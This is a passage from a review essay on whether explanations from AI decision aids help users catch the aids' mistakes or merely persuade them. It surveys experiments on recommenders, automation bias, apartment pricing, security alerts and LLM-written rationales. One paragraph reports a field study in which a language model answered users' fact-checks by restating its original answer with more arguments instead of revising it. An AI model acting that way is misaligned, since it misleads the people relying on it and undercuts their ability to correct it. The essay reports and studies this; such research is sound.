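Later results have been similarly mixed. Poirier (2025), in *Two Essays on the Consumer’s Decision-Making Assisted by Recommendation Agents*, combined 125 studies that compared people using an aid with people who had no aid or had human advice. Across all measures of decision quality, the aids improved decisions by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. The improvement was about 0.27 on measures of what people actually chose and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, on measures of how good they thought their decision was. When Poirier allowed for other differences between the studies,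 the difference between the two kinds of measure shrank to 0.15 and was no longer clearly significant.

The benefit also depended on the comparison group, and was about 0.65 standard deviations smaller when the alternative was a human expert. In one of the more favourable studies (Dellaert et al., 2024), people choosing health insurance made much better choices with an aid than without one, although they examined just as many policies either way.

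These figures measure the effect of having an aid, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of explaining one. Poirier also left out studies with deliberately poor recommendations, so we can learn little from the average about what happens when an aid is wrong. The results are still relevant to explanations because they suggest that people are poor judges of whether a tool has improved their decisions. People also felt that the aids saved them work, but measures of effort such as time spent showed no reduction.

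### What recent recommender studies measure

Most recommender studies from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless rely on what users say about explanations. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) notes that researchers rarely measure the quality of the information in an explanation objectively. When a study reports "effectiveness", the word often refers to users' impressions. For example, Manderlier and colleagues asked whether an explanation allowed people to make an informed decision about whether they would like a film. Participants gave their opinion of each recommended film but did not rate it again after watching.

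In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, 129 participants saw explanations that gave only a film's good points or both good and bad ones. They rated the purely positive explanations higher on every measure, including how well these seemed to help them decide. But an explanation that leaves out a film's faults gives people less to go on and could easily lead them to overestimate it. A second rating after watching would show whether it did. The paper advises caution, partly because participants may already have known some of the films.

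*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* found that explanations written by a language model around a user's viewing history made people more inclined to watch the recommended films. This measures promotion in Bilgic and Mooney's sense. Interviews also showed that many participants had judged the explanation and the film together, although the researchers had asked only about the explanation. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation was bad or that it had accurately described a film the person would not enjoy. Wardatzky and colleagues collected separate ratings of persuasiveness and recommendation quality, but these too were impressions formed from reading.

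*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) also tests understanding. In each of four situations, participants read an explanation and, after it disappeared from the screen, said whether they would accept the recommendation. They then answered two multiple-choice questions with known correct answers. The researchers asked about acceptance first so that the test questions would not draw attention to particular facts. They also state that accepting a recommendation is not by itself evidence of a better decision.

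## The view that users need to see the system's logic to catch its errors

Any aid will sometimes give bad advice, and a long-standing argument for transparency is that it lets people notice when this happens. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl made this argument in the 2000 paper that reported their MovieLens experiments. When a friend recommends a film, people often ask why. If the friend mainly loved the lead actor, someone who can't stand him will discount the advice. Users can't judge a recommender's reasons this way if it shows only a predicted rating.

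Herlocker and colleagues traced a recommender's errors to its model and its data. The model may be wrong for the user, for instance by assuming that people who agree about comedies will also agree about horror films. The data may contain too few ratings, bad ratings, or ratings that conflict. In their example, a user, Jane, receives a recommendation for an obscure art film. She inspects the ratings of the five neighbours behind it and decides to trust it. If so few ratings had been split, she could have decided not to.

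*Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (Cummings, 2004) describes automation bias, users' tendency to ignore or not search for information that contradicts a computer's solution once they have accepted that solution as correct. Cummings was writing about fields such as aviation and military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid can be perfectly reliable. Users are there partly to catch the aid's errors, but they will not catch many if they have stopped looking for contrary evidence.

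The argument is strongest when the user has information the aid lacks. Suppose a clinical aid recommends 2 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and a nurse has typed a patient's weight as 95 kg instead of 59 kg. The aid recommends 190 mg when the right dose is 118 mg. Both doses look plausible, so a doctor who sees only the recommendation has little reason to object. If the screen also shows the weight, a doctor who has just examined the slim patient can spot the mistake at once.

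For an explanation to prevent an error in this way, four things have to be true:

- The explanation conveys the aid's logic.
- The user comes to understand that logic.
- Understanding it reveals when the advice is wrong.
- The user acts on what she has noticed.

The argument requires all four steps to succeed. If each step succeeded 80% of the time when the earlier ones had, users would correct 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the errors. Many explanations fail at the first step because they do not reflect the system's real reasoning, but the later steps can fail even when the explanation is accurate.

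This view also implies that users who see the system's logic should follow wrong advice less often and right advice no less often. These two rates determine how accurate their decisions are. Only an experiment that includes wrong advice can test this prediction, so many studies of recommender systems cannot.

### Whether explanations help people understand an aid

Explanations can teach people how a system works. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, studied this with more than 200 participants. A context-aware system acts on what it senses about a person's situation. A wristband, for instance, might use heart rate and pace to infer whether its wearer is exercising. A "why" explanation would give the readings that led it to report exercise, and a "why not" explanation would give those that kept it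 from reporting something else.

Participants saw examples of a system operating, with different kinds of explanation, and then took a test of their understanding. Those who saw "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. "Why not" explanations led to less understanding, although participants still performed adequately.

The participants' test results are better evidence of understanding than the ratings of clarity that many recommender studies collect. It is less clear how the increase in trust supports the argument. To catch errors, people need to trust a system less in the cases where it is wrong, and a higher average level of trust does not show whether they would.

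*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) examined how well people understand a model and how well they correct its mistakes. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression, a model that adds or subtracts a set amount for each feature of the apartment.

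Some participants saw a clear model, which displayed these amounts, and others saw a black box, which displayed only the predicted price. Each model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. All participants could see the eight facts about every apartment, and the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded prices with one exception. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

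In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, made their own, and then learned the true price. For each of the next twelve apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The gap between their guess and the model's prediction measured how well they understood the model.

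People who saw the clear model with two features guessed its predictions best, but those who saw the clear model with eight features guessed worse than everyone else, including people who could not see how the model worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new participants. They had not planned the analysis of the eight-feature model, but the difference was large both times. Showing the full logic helped people understand the model only when it was very simple, which is a problem for aids whose computations are too complex to show in full.

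### Whether understanding exposes mistakes

The last two apartments in the series tested whether people could catch a serious error. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the two surplus bathrooms raised the price by $700,000, almost as much as the floor area did. The price was far too high because the model did not adjust for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment could use. Anyone looking at the clear model could see the $350,000 per bathroom that caused the error.

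Yet participants who saw the clear model corrected this price less than those who saw the black box. Unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause, because the same thing happened in the second experiment, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones.

The apartment was invented, so it had no true price. The researchers counted any move away from the model's price as a correction, which is reasonable for such an implausible figure but doesn't show whose estimates were most accurate. The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and its results were less consistent. In both experiments, people with a clear model estimated its sale price less accurately than people with a black box, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction. People with no model made better estimates than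 either group. For the other ten apartments, having a model clearly helped.

The table shows how the result changed over the four experiments. It includes only participants whose results are relevant to comparing clear and black-box models.

| Experiment | People compared | What was different | People with a clear model corrected the largest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 998 | New York prices | Less |
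| Second | 598 | Prices divided by ten | Less |
| Third | 802 | Own estimates of all twelve apartments before meeting the model | About equally |
| Fourth, no warning | 397 | Two-feature models only, no guessing of the model's price | Less |
| Fourth, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | About equally |

Seeing the logic did not help people use good predictions either. For ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model's predicted price than by adjusting it. Those who saw the simple, clear model adjusted its predictions about as much as those who saw the eight-feature black box.

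The third experiment tested this using weight of advice, which is how far a person moves her estimate towards the advice, divided by the gap between her first estimate and the advice. If she first estimates $800,000, the model predicts $1,200,000 and she settles on $1,000,000, the weight is 200,000/400,000 = 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the two presentations.

### Why a visible flaw can go unnoticed

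Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why the clear model made people worse at catching mistakes. One is information overload, in which a screen full of numbers keeps people from noticing that an apartment is unusual. The other is anchoring, in which people's next estimate shifts toward a number they have just seen or written down.

Anchoring may have hurt the estimates of the people who understood the model best. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's price while they made their final estimate. Those with a simple, clear model guessed its price accurately, so the number they saw was much too high. Those with a black box apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they started from a lower number and made better final estimates.

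The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people with the clear model still corrected its mistakes less than people with the black box, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also showed half of the participants a message in red that pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. These participants corrected the model more, and the difference between the clear model and the black box essentially disappeared. This fits the idea that the details of the model had distracted people from the details of the apartment.

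"Overload" may be too strong a word, since the clear model in that experiment used only two features. The display may instead have drawn people's attention to the wrong place. It highlighted bathrooms and floor area, while the clue to the error was the number of bedrooms, which the model did not use. The red message mentioned bedrooms, so it would have corrected this problem too. If so, explaining what information an aid used could make people less likely to notice what it left out.

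In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. They may have noticed the odd apartments because they had nothing else to distract them. But they also had not watched the model do well on ordinary apartments in a practice round, so they may have trusted it less from the start. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

A pilot for the third experiment revealed a further difficulty. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the simple, clear model soon began to make estimates close to the predictions they had not yet seen. They had probably learned its prices per bathroom and per square foot and applied them. This can help, because the model was usually more accurate than they were. But a person who has adopted an aid's rule is less likely to notice when the rule fails, since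 her own judgement will fail in the same cases.

### When people do find faults

Defenders of the error-detection argument can reply that this was a hard test. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for accuracy. All ten practice apartments had ordinary layouts, so participants learned from the feedback that the model was fairly good, but not where it went wrong.

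Transparency did help the researchers themselves find the flaw. They designed the odd apartments after seeing from the model's figures that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they remark that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were experts looking for the model's weaknesses, which is a different task from using it to price one apartment after another.

Other work on finding faults also suggests that the procedure matters. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, adapted the after-action review, a military routine for analysing what happened on a mission and why. According to an account of this line of research on the AI website AIhub, reviewers who explored an AI system however they liked had very uneven success. With a structured review, participants found far more faults, and more consistently. Alan Fern, one of the researchers,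 concluded that a structured process is important for using such tools successfully.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can find faults in an AI system, but it supports a narrower claim than the one about Jane. The reviewers knew they were supposed to look for faults. A person choosing a film or a treatment has a different task and mostly sees correct advice. A review could still help that person indirectly, if its findings led to a better aid or to a warning about the cases the aid handles badly.

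Users might also learn an aid's weaknesses through experience, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a letter responding to research on whether people and AI do better together. Feedback on the right answer after each case helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. Explanations may help by directing attention to the features that matter and indicating how the AI uses them. The letter predicts that this will be most useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases, so people have to learn when to rely on which.

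The apartment experiments gave this process little chance to work, because nobody received feedback on an unusual apartment before seeing one in the test. But the letter's suggestion also changes the purpose of an explanation. Jane has to find the flaw in a single recommendation by inspecting it, whereas a user who learns from feedback can be fooled several times and still end up knowing when to be careful, as long as errors are common enough to learn from and somebody eventually finds out the right answer.

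Whether seeing the system's logic helps users catch errors also depends on how much time they have. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, start from the premise that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate and time pressure can make it less accurate. They studied the two together in a task where participants managed uninhabited vehicles. Cummings had also warned that automation bias can be worse when decisions are urgent, so people may be least able to study an explanation when they most need to catch an error.

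Experiments with other tasks have produced evidence for and against this view. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, start from the same premise as Herlocker and colleagues, that people find it difficult to validate a prediction when they cannot see how the AI made it. They found that explainable AI improved people's performance. This supports the view, although people can perform better overall by accepting more good advice as well as by rejecting more bad advice.

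Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested the point about bad advice more directly in five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human resources employees. They gave participants both correct and incorrect advice. In three of the experiments they also varied the explanation, using heatmaps in two and charts in the other. They had expected accurate and explainable advice to improve decisions, but the explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice.

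A defender could answer that a heatmap conveys logic poorly. It highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction, but leaves the reader to work out why they did. This is a fair reason not to treat the heatmap result as a refutation, but it does not apply to the apartment experiments, in which people saw the clear model's complete calculation.

### Whether people act on a known weakness

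A user who understands where an aid goes wrong still has to change what she does. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its own verdict.

At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Knowing why it might err increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

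After the students in this study learned about a weakness in the aid, they relied on it more, so the study is not evidence that explaining an aid's errors reduces automation bias. The explanation stopped some students from rejecting a good aid, but it led others to rely on an aid that was not accurate enough to justify it. As the accuracy formula implies, following all of an aid's advice more often helps only if the aid is right more than half the time.

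A likely reason is that people treat errors as evidence about the whole system. An unexplained mistake on an easy slide suggests that the aid could fail anywhere. Once people know why the aid made the mistake, it looks like an exception, and the rest of the aid's advice seems safe again. The explanation also may not help them find the next mistake. A student who knows that the aid sometimes mistakes a bush for a soldier still has to work out whether the shape on this slide is a bush, which is what she wanted help with.

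The apartment experiments give somewhat more encouraging evidence that people will act on a problem once they notice it. When the red message pointed out an odd layout, people moved further from the model's price, whether or not they could see how the model worked. But the message also included an instruction to take the layout into account, and some people may just have been following it. The researchers also had to know which apartments were unusual in order to show the message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers could train a second model to detect such cases and alert the user.

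People's opinion of an aid may not always determine how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, participants were slightly more confident in the predictions of the simple clear model than in those of the black box with eight features, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was smaller and no longer significant in the second experiment, so this is only weak evidence.

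The most relevant recent result supporting this view comes from Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. They studied a task in which an operator manages a constantly changing process with support from an AI system, and found that explaining the system's weaknesses improved the joint performance of person and AI. In the camouflage studies, by contrast, explaining why the aid might err made people rely on it more, even when they should not have.

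The tasks and the aids were different, so the two results do not contradict each other. The results may differ because the situations in which a weakness matters are easier to recognise in some tasks than in others. A driver who knows that a navigation aid has old maps of one district can ignore it there and use it everywhere else, without knowing how it calculates a route. A student who knows that an aid makes errors with certain shapes has no such boundary to go by. If this explains the difference, users who want to catch errors may need an accurate description of where an aid fails more than they need to see its logic.

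## The view that explanations persuade whether or not the advice is right

Showing users an aid's logic often fails to expose its errors, and might even make them harder to see. On this view, an explanation gives users reasons to agree, and they can find those reasons convincing even when the advice is wrong.

A wrong recommendation usually has some evidence in its favour. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from a program that could highlight the words behind its classification. One review ended negatively, but a reader who saw highlights only in the opening sentence could easily stop there and miss the ending. Such an explanation misleads by leaving out the opposing evidence, even though it contains nothing false.

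This view predicts that an explanation raises both the rate at which people follow right advice (a in the scoring formula) and the rate at which they follow wrong advice (b), while the error-detection view predicts that b falls. To distinguish these views, an experimenter has to compare how often people follow the same advice, some of it wrong, with and without an explanation.

### Security analysts and the NIMBLE prototype

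Ehrlich, Kirk and colleagues (2011), in *Taking advice from intelligent systems*, tested these predictions on 18 professional network security analysts, who watch for attacks on customers' computer networks. Detection software sends the analysts alerts, many of them false, and they have a few minutes to decide what kind of incident each one represents and how urgent it is. Rasmussen, Ehrlich and colleagues (2010), from the same IBM team, appear to describe the same experiment in *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations*.

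The analysts' aid, a prototype called NIMBLE, based its suggestions on how analysts had classified similar past alerts. To find these, it condensed the events behind each new alert, about 107 on average, into a map of which machines had contacted which others and what suspicious patterns the detection software had found in the traffic. It then compared this map with the maps of past alerts, pairing up the parts as closely as it could, and scored each match from 0 to 1.

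Suppose an alert shows one outside machine probing thirty machines on a customer's network. If a past alert had the same shape and an analyst had filed it as a scan, NIMBLE might suggest "scan". When the analyst selected a suggestion, NIMBLE justified it by shading the matching parts of the new alert in orange, darker for closer matches. A connection between machines turned dark orange if it showed exactly the same patterns as in the past alert, medium orange if some patterns overlapped, and light orange if the resemblance was looser. The analyst could hover over a shaded part to see the differences.

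Each analyst classified 24 alerts by choosing from 11 incident types and two priorities, with a target of two minutes per alert. For each alert, they saw either no suggestions, three suggestions, or three suggestions with justifications. The researchers also varied whether the three suggestions included the correct answer and whether the alert appeared as a diagram or a table.

An answer counted as correct if its type and priority both matched the historical record. A random guess would be right about 4.5% of the time (1 in 22). But the record was another analyst's judgement, made with information that the participants lacked, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable.

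In the 2010 report, the analysts' accuracy averaged 31% when the alert appeared as a diagram and 26% when it appeared as a table. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between no suggestions, bare suggestions and justified ones. However, justifications raised accuracy with the diagram and lowered it with the table. They also slowed the analysts down and left their confidence unchanged. The analysts still rated justified suggestions as more helpful than bare ones, at 3.67 against 3.06 out of 5.

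According to *Paper Reading #32*, a student's summary of the 2011 paper, justifications helped when one of the suggestions was correct. When none was, neither suggestions nor justifications made any difference on average. This result is milder than the paper's subtitle, "the double-edged sword of explanations", might suggest. The harm appeared in a separate analysis of individual analysts. Those who valued the recommendations most were more likely to follow them, which helped them when a correct one was available and hurt them when none was.

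That analysis is weaker evidence about explanations than it may appear. The researchers controlled which alerts came with justifications, but not how much each analyst valued the advice. The result therefore shows that some analysts were more easily misled, but not that the justifications misled them. In the 2010 report, analysts rated the suggestions after finishing all the trials. If the 2011 analysis used those ratings, some analysts may have rated the suggestions highly because they had just followed so many of them.

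The average result does not rule out harm either. Each analyst saw only four alerts where all three justified suggestions were wrong, for a total of 72 decisions. If justifications had cut accuracy on these from 28% to 18%, the analysts would have made about seven more mistakes, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The wrong suggestions may also have been too easy to dismiss. NIMBLE always offered three, even when nothing in its records was a good match, and analysts found some of the resulting comparisons unintelligible. One said he discarded a suggestion that went against his gut feeling if it came without a justification. A justification made him look again, since it might reveal something he had missed or prove "completely bogus". Analysts also saw all three suggestions on the screen, each with its own justification, so they could weigh the reasons against one another. A harder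 test would use an aid that gives only one plausible recommendation, with a justification for it.

The later study *Too Much to Trust* (2025) suggests that a good explanation can reassure security analysts even when the system is less accurate. In its survey of 248 people and 24 interviews, participants consistently said they would accept an AI system's output, even at lower predictive accuracy, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They might behave differently in practice, since analysts in the IBM experiment also spoke of their independence while some of them followed suggestions closely.

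### An aid about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the persuasion view, from 1,626 users and three tasks. In two tasks, users judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. In the third, they answered multiple-choice reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

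The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, and for the law school questions it was a written argument for the answer. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly increase this gain. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

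This finding is stronger evidence than the one from the security analysts because the sample was much larger and the pattern appeared in several tasks. The comparison was also demanding, since the group without explanations could already see the AI's confidence. Explanations might have looked more useful if that group had seen only the recommendation.

One possible remedy for one-sided explanations is to show the evidence for both answers. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a pilot study with beer reviews, giving one group highlights for both the positive and the negative reading, in different colours. These participants were less inclined to follow wrong advice than those who saw highlights only for the AI's answer. But they did worse overall, perhaps because seeing the case for the other answer also made them less inclined to agree with good advice.

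The researchers then tried an adaptive version, which gave reasons only for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and for the alternative as well when it was not. This version showed signs of moving people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but did not significantly improve final accuracy over other kinds of explanation.

### Who is swayed

People differ in how open they are to persuasion. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) studied this with 529 participants and a game called the Diner's Dilemma. Three diners repeatedly eat out and split the bill equally, and each orders either a hotdog or a lobster. Ordering lobster always earns a diner more points in a single round, because the others cover two-thirds of its cost. For instance, if the other two order hotdogs, a diner earns 24 points with lobster and 20 with a hotdog. But if all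 three order lobster, each earns only 13.33.

The two companions were simulated and mostly copied the participant's previous order. They also sometimes betrayed a cooperative participant or forgave a selfish one, so the best order depended on how often they did each. An adviser called the Dining Guru estimated these rates and recommended a dish. The researchers varied whether it explained its advice, how much of the work it did automatically and how many errors it made. Participants made the best choice in 59% of rounds on average, so most of them could have benefited from help.

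Participants said beforehand how familiar they were with games of this kind, and the researchers measured their actual expertise separately. Those who claimed more familiarity reported more trust in the adviser but followed it less. Explanations swayed only people who claimed very little familiarity, yet Schaffer and colleagues also report that explanations led to automation bias among those who claimed more.

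The last two findings seem to conflict, since automation bias usually means relying too much on a system. Both could be true if the more confident players paid less attention to the game when they had explanations but did not follow the advice more often. Schaffer and colleagues connect automation bias with this kind of inattention. If that is what happened, an explanation can make errors harder to notice even for someone it does not persuade.

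These results also suggest that the effect of explanations in an experiment depends on who takes part. Many researchers recruit members of the public who have never done the task before, and these people may be the easiest to persuade. But self-reported familiarity is not the same as skill, and some of the people who ignored the Dining Guru would have done better to follow its advice.

A poor explanation can also make people less willing to follow advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had been winners or losers. An AI gave them predictions either without an explanation or with a "bogus" one, written to be plausible but not to reflect how the AI worked. People tended to favour their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. Many people have firm opinions about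 pop songs, so the explanations may have given them something to disagree with.

### Advice explained by language models

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer. If explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right, those written by language models should be especially persuasive.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Participants used a short list of facts to judge either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. They all saw predictions by GPT-4o (used in March 2025), which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the wording of the request. One group saw only the predictions, while the others also read explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.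 Participants made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would increase this effect, but the effect tapered off with the extremely persuasive style, which may have put people off.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that agreement with wrong predictions rose as much as agreement with right ones, and in some cases more. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This is what we would expect if the persuasion view were right, although an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than the main result.

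In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real proposals for a challenge on global health equity. The proposals had been submitted to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, and the screeners decided which should advance to the next stage. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and the same recommendation with a written rationale.

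Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Seeing a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed GPT-4's recommendations to pass a proposal or to fail it on objective criteria (matters of fact). When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria (matters of personal judgement), screeners with a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those without one. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

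Later versions of the study added measures of decision quality. Lane and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that across 3,002 decisions, screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, but adding rationales did not improve their decisions further. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a 2026 version found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read rationales were more likely to reject proposals that an expert panel thought should advance, and less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

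The recommendation seems to have had a larger overall effect than the explanation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company's summary of the 2026 version, reports about 75% agreement with the AI in both AI conditions, compared with 54% among screeners who never saw its recommendations. The rationale's extra influence was mainly on rejections. The panel had only four experts, and on subjective criteria a screener who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. The study is therefore better evidence that rationales persuade than that they make decisions worse.

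Explanations may not always persuade people to follow advice. In the mouse-tracking data, when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to read. Perhaps the rationale gave them a factual claim to check, but screeners who already had doubts may also have clicked more.

Another experiment shows how easily such results can be overstated. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. They first called this a "persuasion paradox". Their August 2026 revision dropped that phrase and reported that differences in error-catching across the four kinds of support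 they tested were not statistically significant (p = .055). The gap may well be real, but its size remains very uncertain.

Not every trial has found that explanations increase agreement. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants broadly welcomed explanations of an AI system's advice on shift plans, but did not accept significantly more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan itself, which was the evidence they needed to check.

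### What the advice does without an explanation

People often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation, so experimenters need to separate the effect of an answer from the effect of the reasons given for it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). They chose hard questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and let participants decline to answer. When AI was available, almost nobody declined. Participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the effect but did not remove it.

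These experiments show how much an answer can influence people without an explanation. They can't show that explanations persuade, because they did not vary whether the advice came with one. If most people already accept an unexplained answer, few remain to be persuaded by an explanation. An experiment could then find little difference between people who saw explanations and people who didn't, even though both groups relied on the AI far too much.

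The same difficulty affects *Who's Aligned to Whom*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

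When asked to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent. This suggests that people adopt an aid's reasons as their own. But no group received the agent's preferences without its arguments, so some specialists may have deferred to the agent first and used its arguments only when asked to justify their choices. Both options were also defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake.

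A conversational aid can also produce more arguments for its advice when the user objects. State of AI summarises a field study by Randazzo and colleagues with more than 70 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. When consultants checked a language model's facts or pointed out an inconsistency, it tended to restate its original answer with more supporting material instead of revising it. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". It is a particular problem if explanations are meant to expose errors, because checking the advice gives the user more reasons to accept it.

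### The reply that persuasion helps when the aid is usually right

Explanations that persuade people whether or not the advice is right can still improve decisions when the aid is usually right, as the scoring formula implies. A doctor who habitually rejects sound advice may make better decisions overall with persuasive explanations, even if they occasionally convince her of something false.

Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which they say explanations raised people's accuracy, which fits this reply. The table shows four of these studies.

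| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

People did much better with the AI than without it, though part of the gain came from the advice rather than its explanation. The AI alone would have done better in every case. Bansal and colleagues therefore argue that these studies show little about whether explanations help people and AI work together, since the best policy would have been to leave the people out. A defender of the studies can answer that this is often legally or ethically impossible. If a person has to make the final decision, bringing her closer to the AI's accuracy is a benefit.

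Whether persuasion helps depends on which advice people would otherwise have rejected, as well as on how often the aid is right. An explanation can only change the mind of someone who was going to disagree. Suppose it wins over a fraction f of those cases, whether the advice is right or wrong. With two options, accuracy changes by:

f × [p(1 − a) − (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The first term in the brackets is the share of all cases in which the user rejects right advice, and the second is the share in which she rejects wrong advice. Persuasion helps if the first is larger.

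The user in the earlier scoring example, whose aid is right 80% of the time, rejects right advice in 24% of all cases and wrong advice in 10%. If an explanation persuades her to follow half of the advice she would have rejected, whether or not it is right, her accuracy rises from 66% to 73%. Another user of the same aid might follow 95% of its right advice and only 30% of its wrong advice. He rejects right advice in 4% of all cases and wrong advice in 14%. Because most of the advice he rejects is wrong, the same explanation lowers his accuracy from 90% to 85%.

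This may explain why the studies found different results. People trying to spot fake reviews did little better than chance on their own, so their disagreements with the AI carried almost no information and they had much to gain from agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people were about as accurate as the AI, where the gains and losses from extra agreement roughly cancelled out.

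The trial by Marusich and colleagues does not settle whether explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong. With an AI that was right 72% of the time, explanations that raised agreement with right and wrong predictions by 5 percentage points each would have improved people's accuracy by only about 2 points. With 80 people in each group making 20 decisions each, the researchers could easily have missed a gain that small.

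The reply also holds only if all mistakes are equally bad. The MIT Solve screeners were making a first cut, so a weak proposal they let through would be evaluated again, whereas a strong one they rejected was out. According to Okoone's summary, rationales led screeners to advance fewer weak proposals but reject more strong ones. With explanations that have this effect, the programme could lose some of its best candidates even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same.

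## The view that users judge the system's method instead of its advice

A persuasive explanation makes a case for one recommendation. Solomon argues that people can also be won over by how the aid works in general. A user who sees only a recommendation has only that to evaluate. If she also sees the aid's inner logic, she may decide whether to follow the advice based on whether she likes the method.

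On this view, transparency can increase over-reliance, because users who approve of the method may stop checking the system's advice. Solomon says this may be why explanations did not protect some of the security analysts studied by Ehrlich and colleagues from poor suggestions.

### Understanding a method and approving of it

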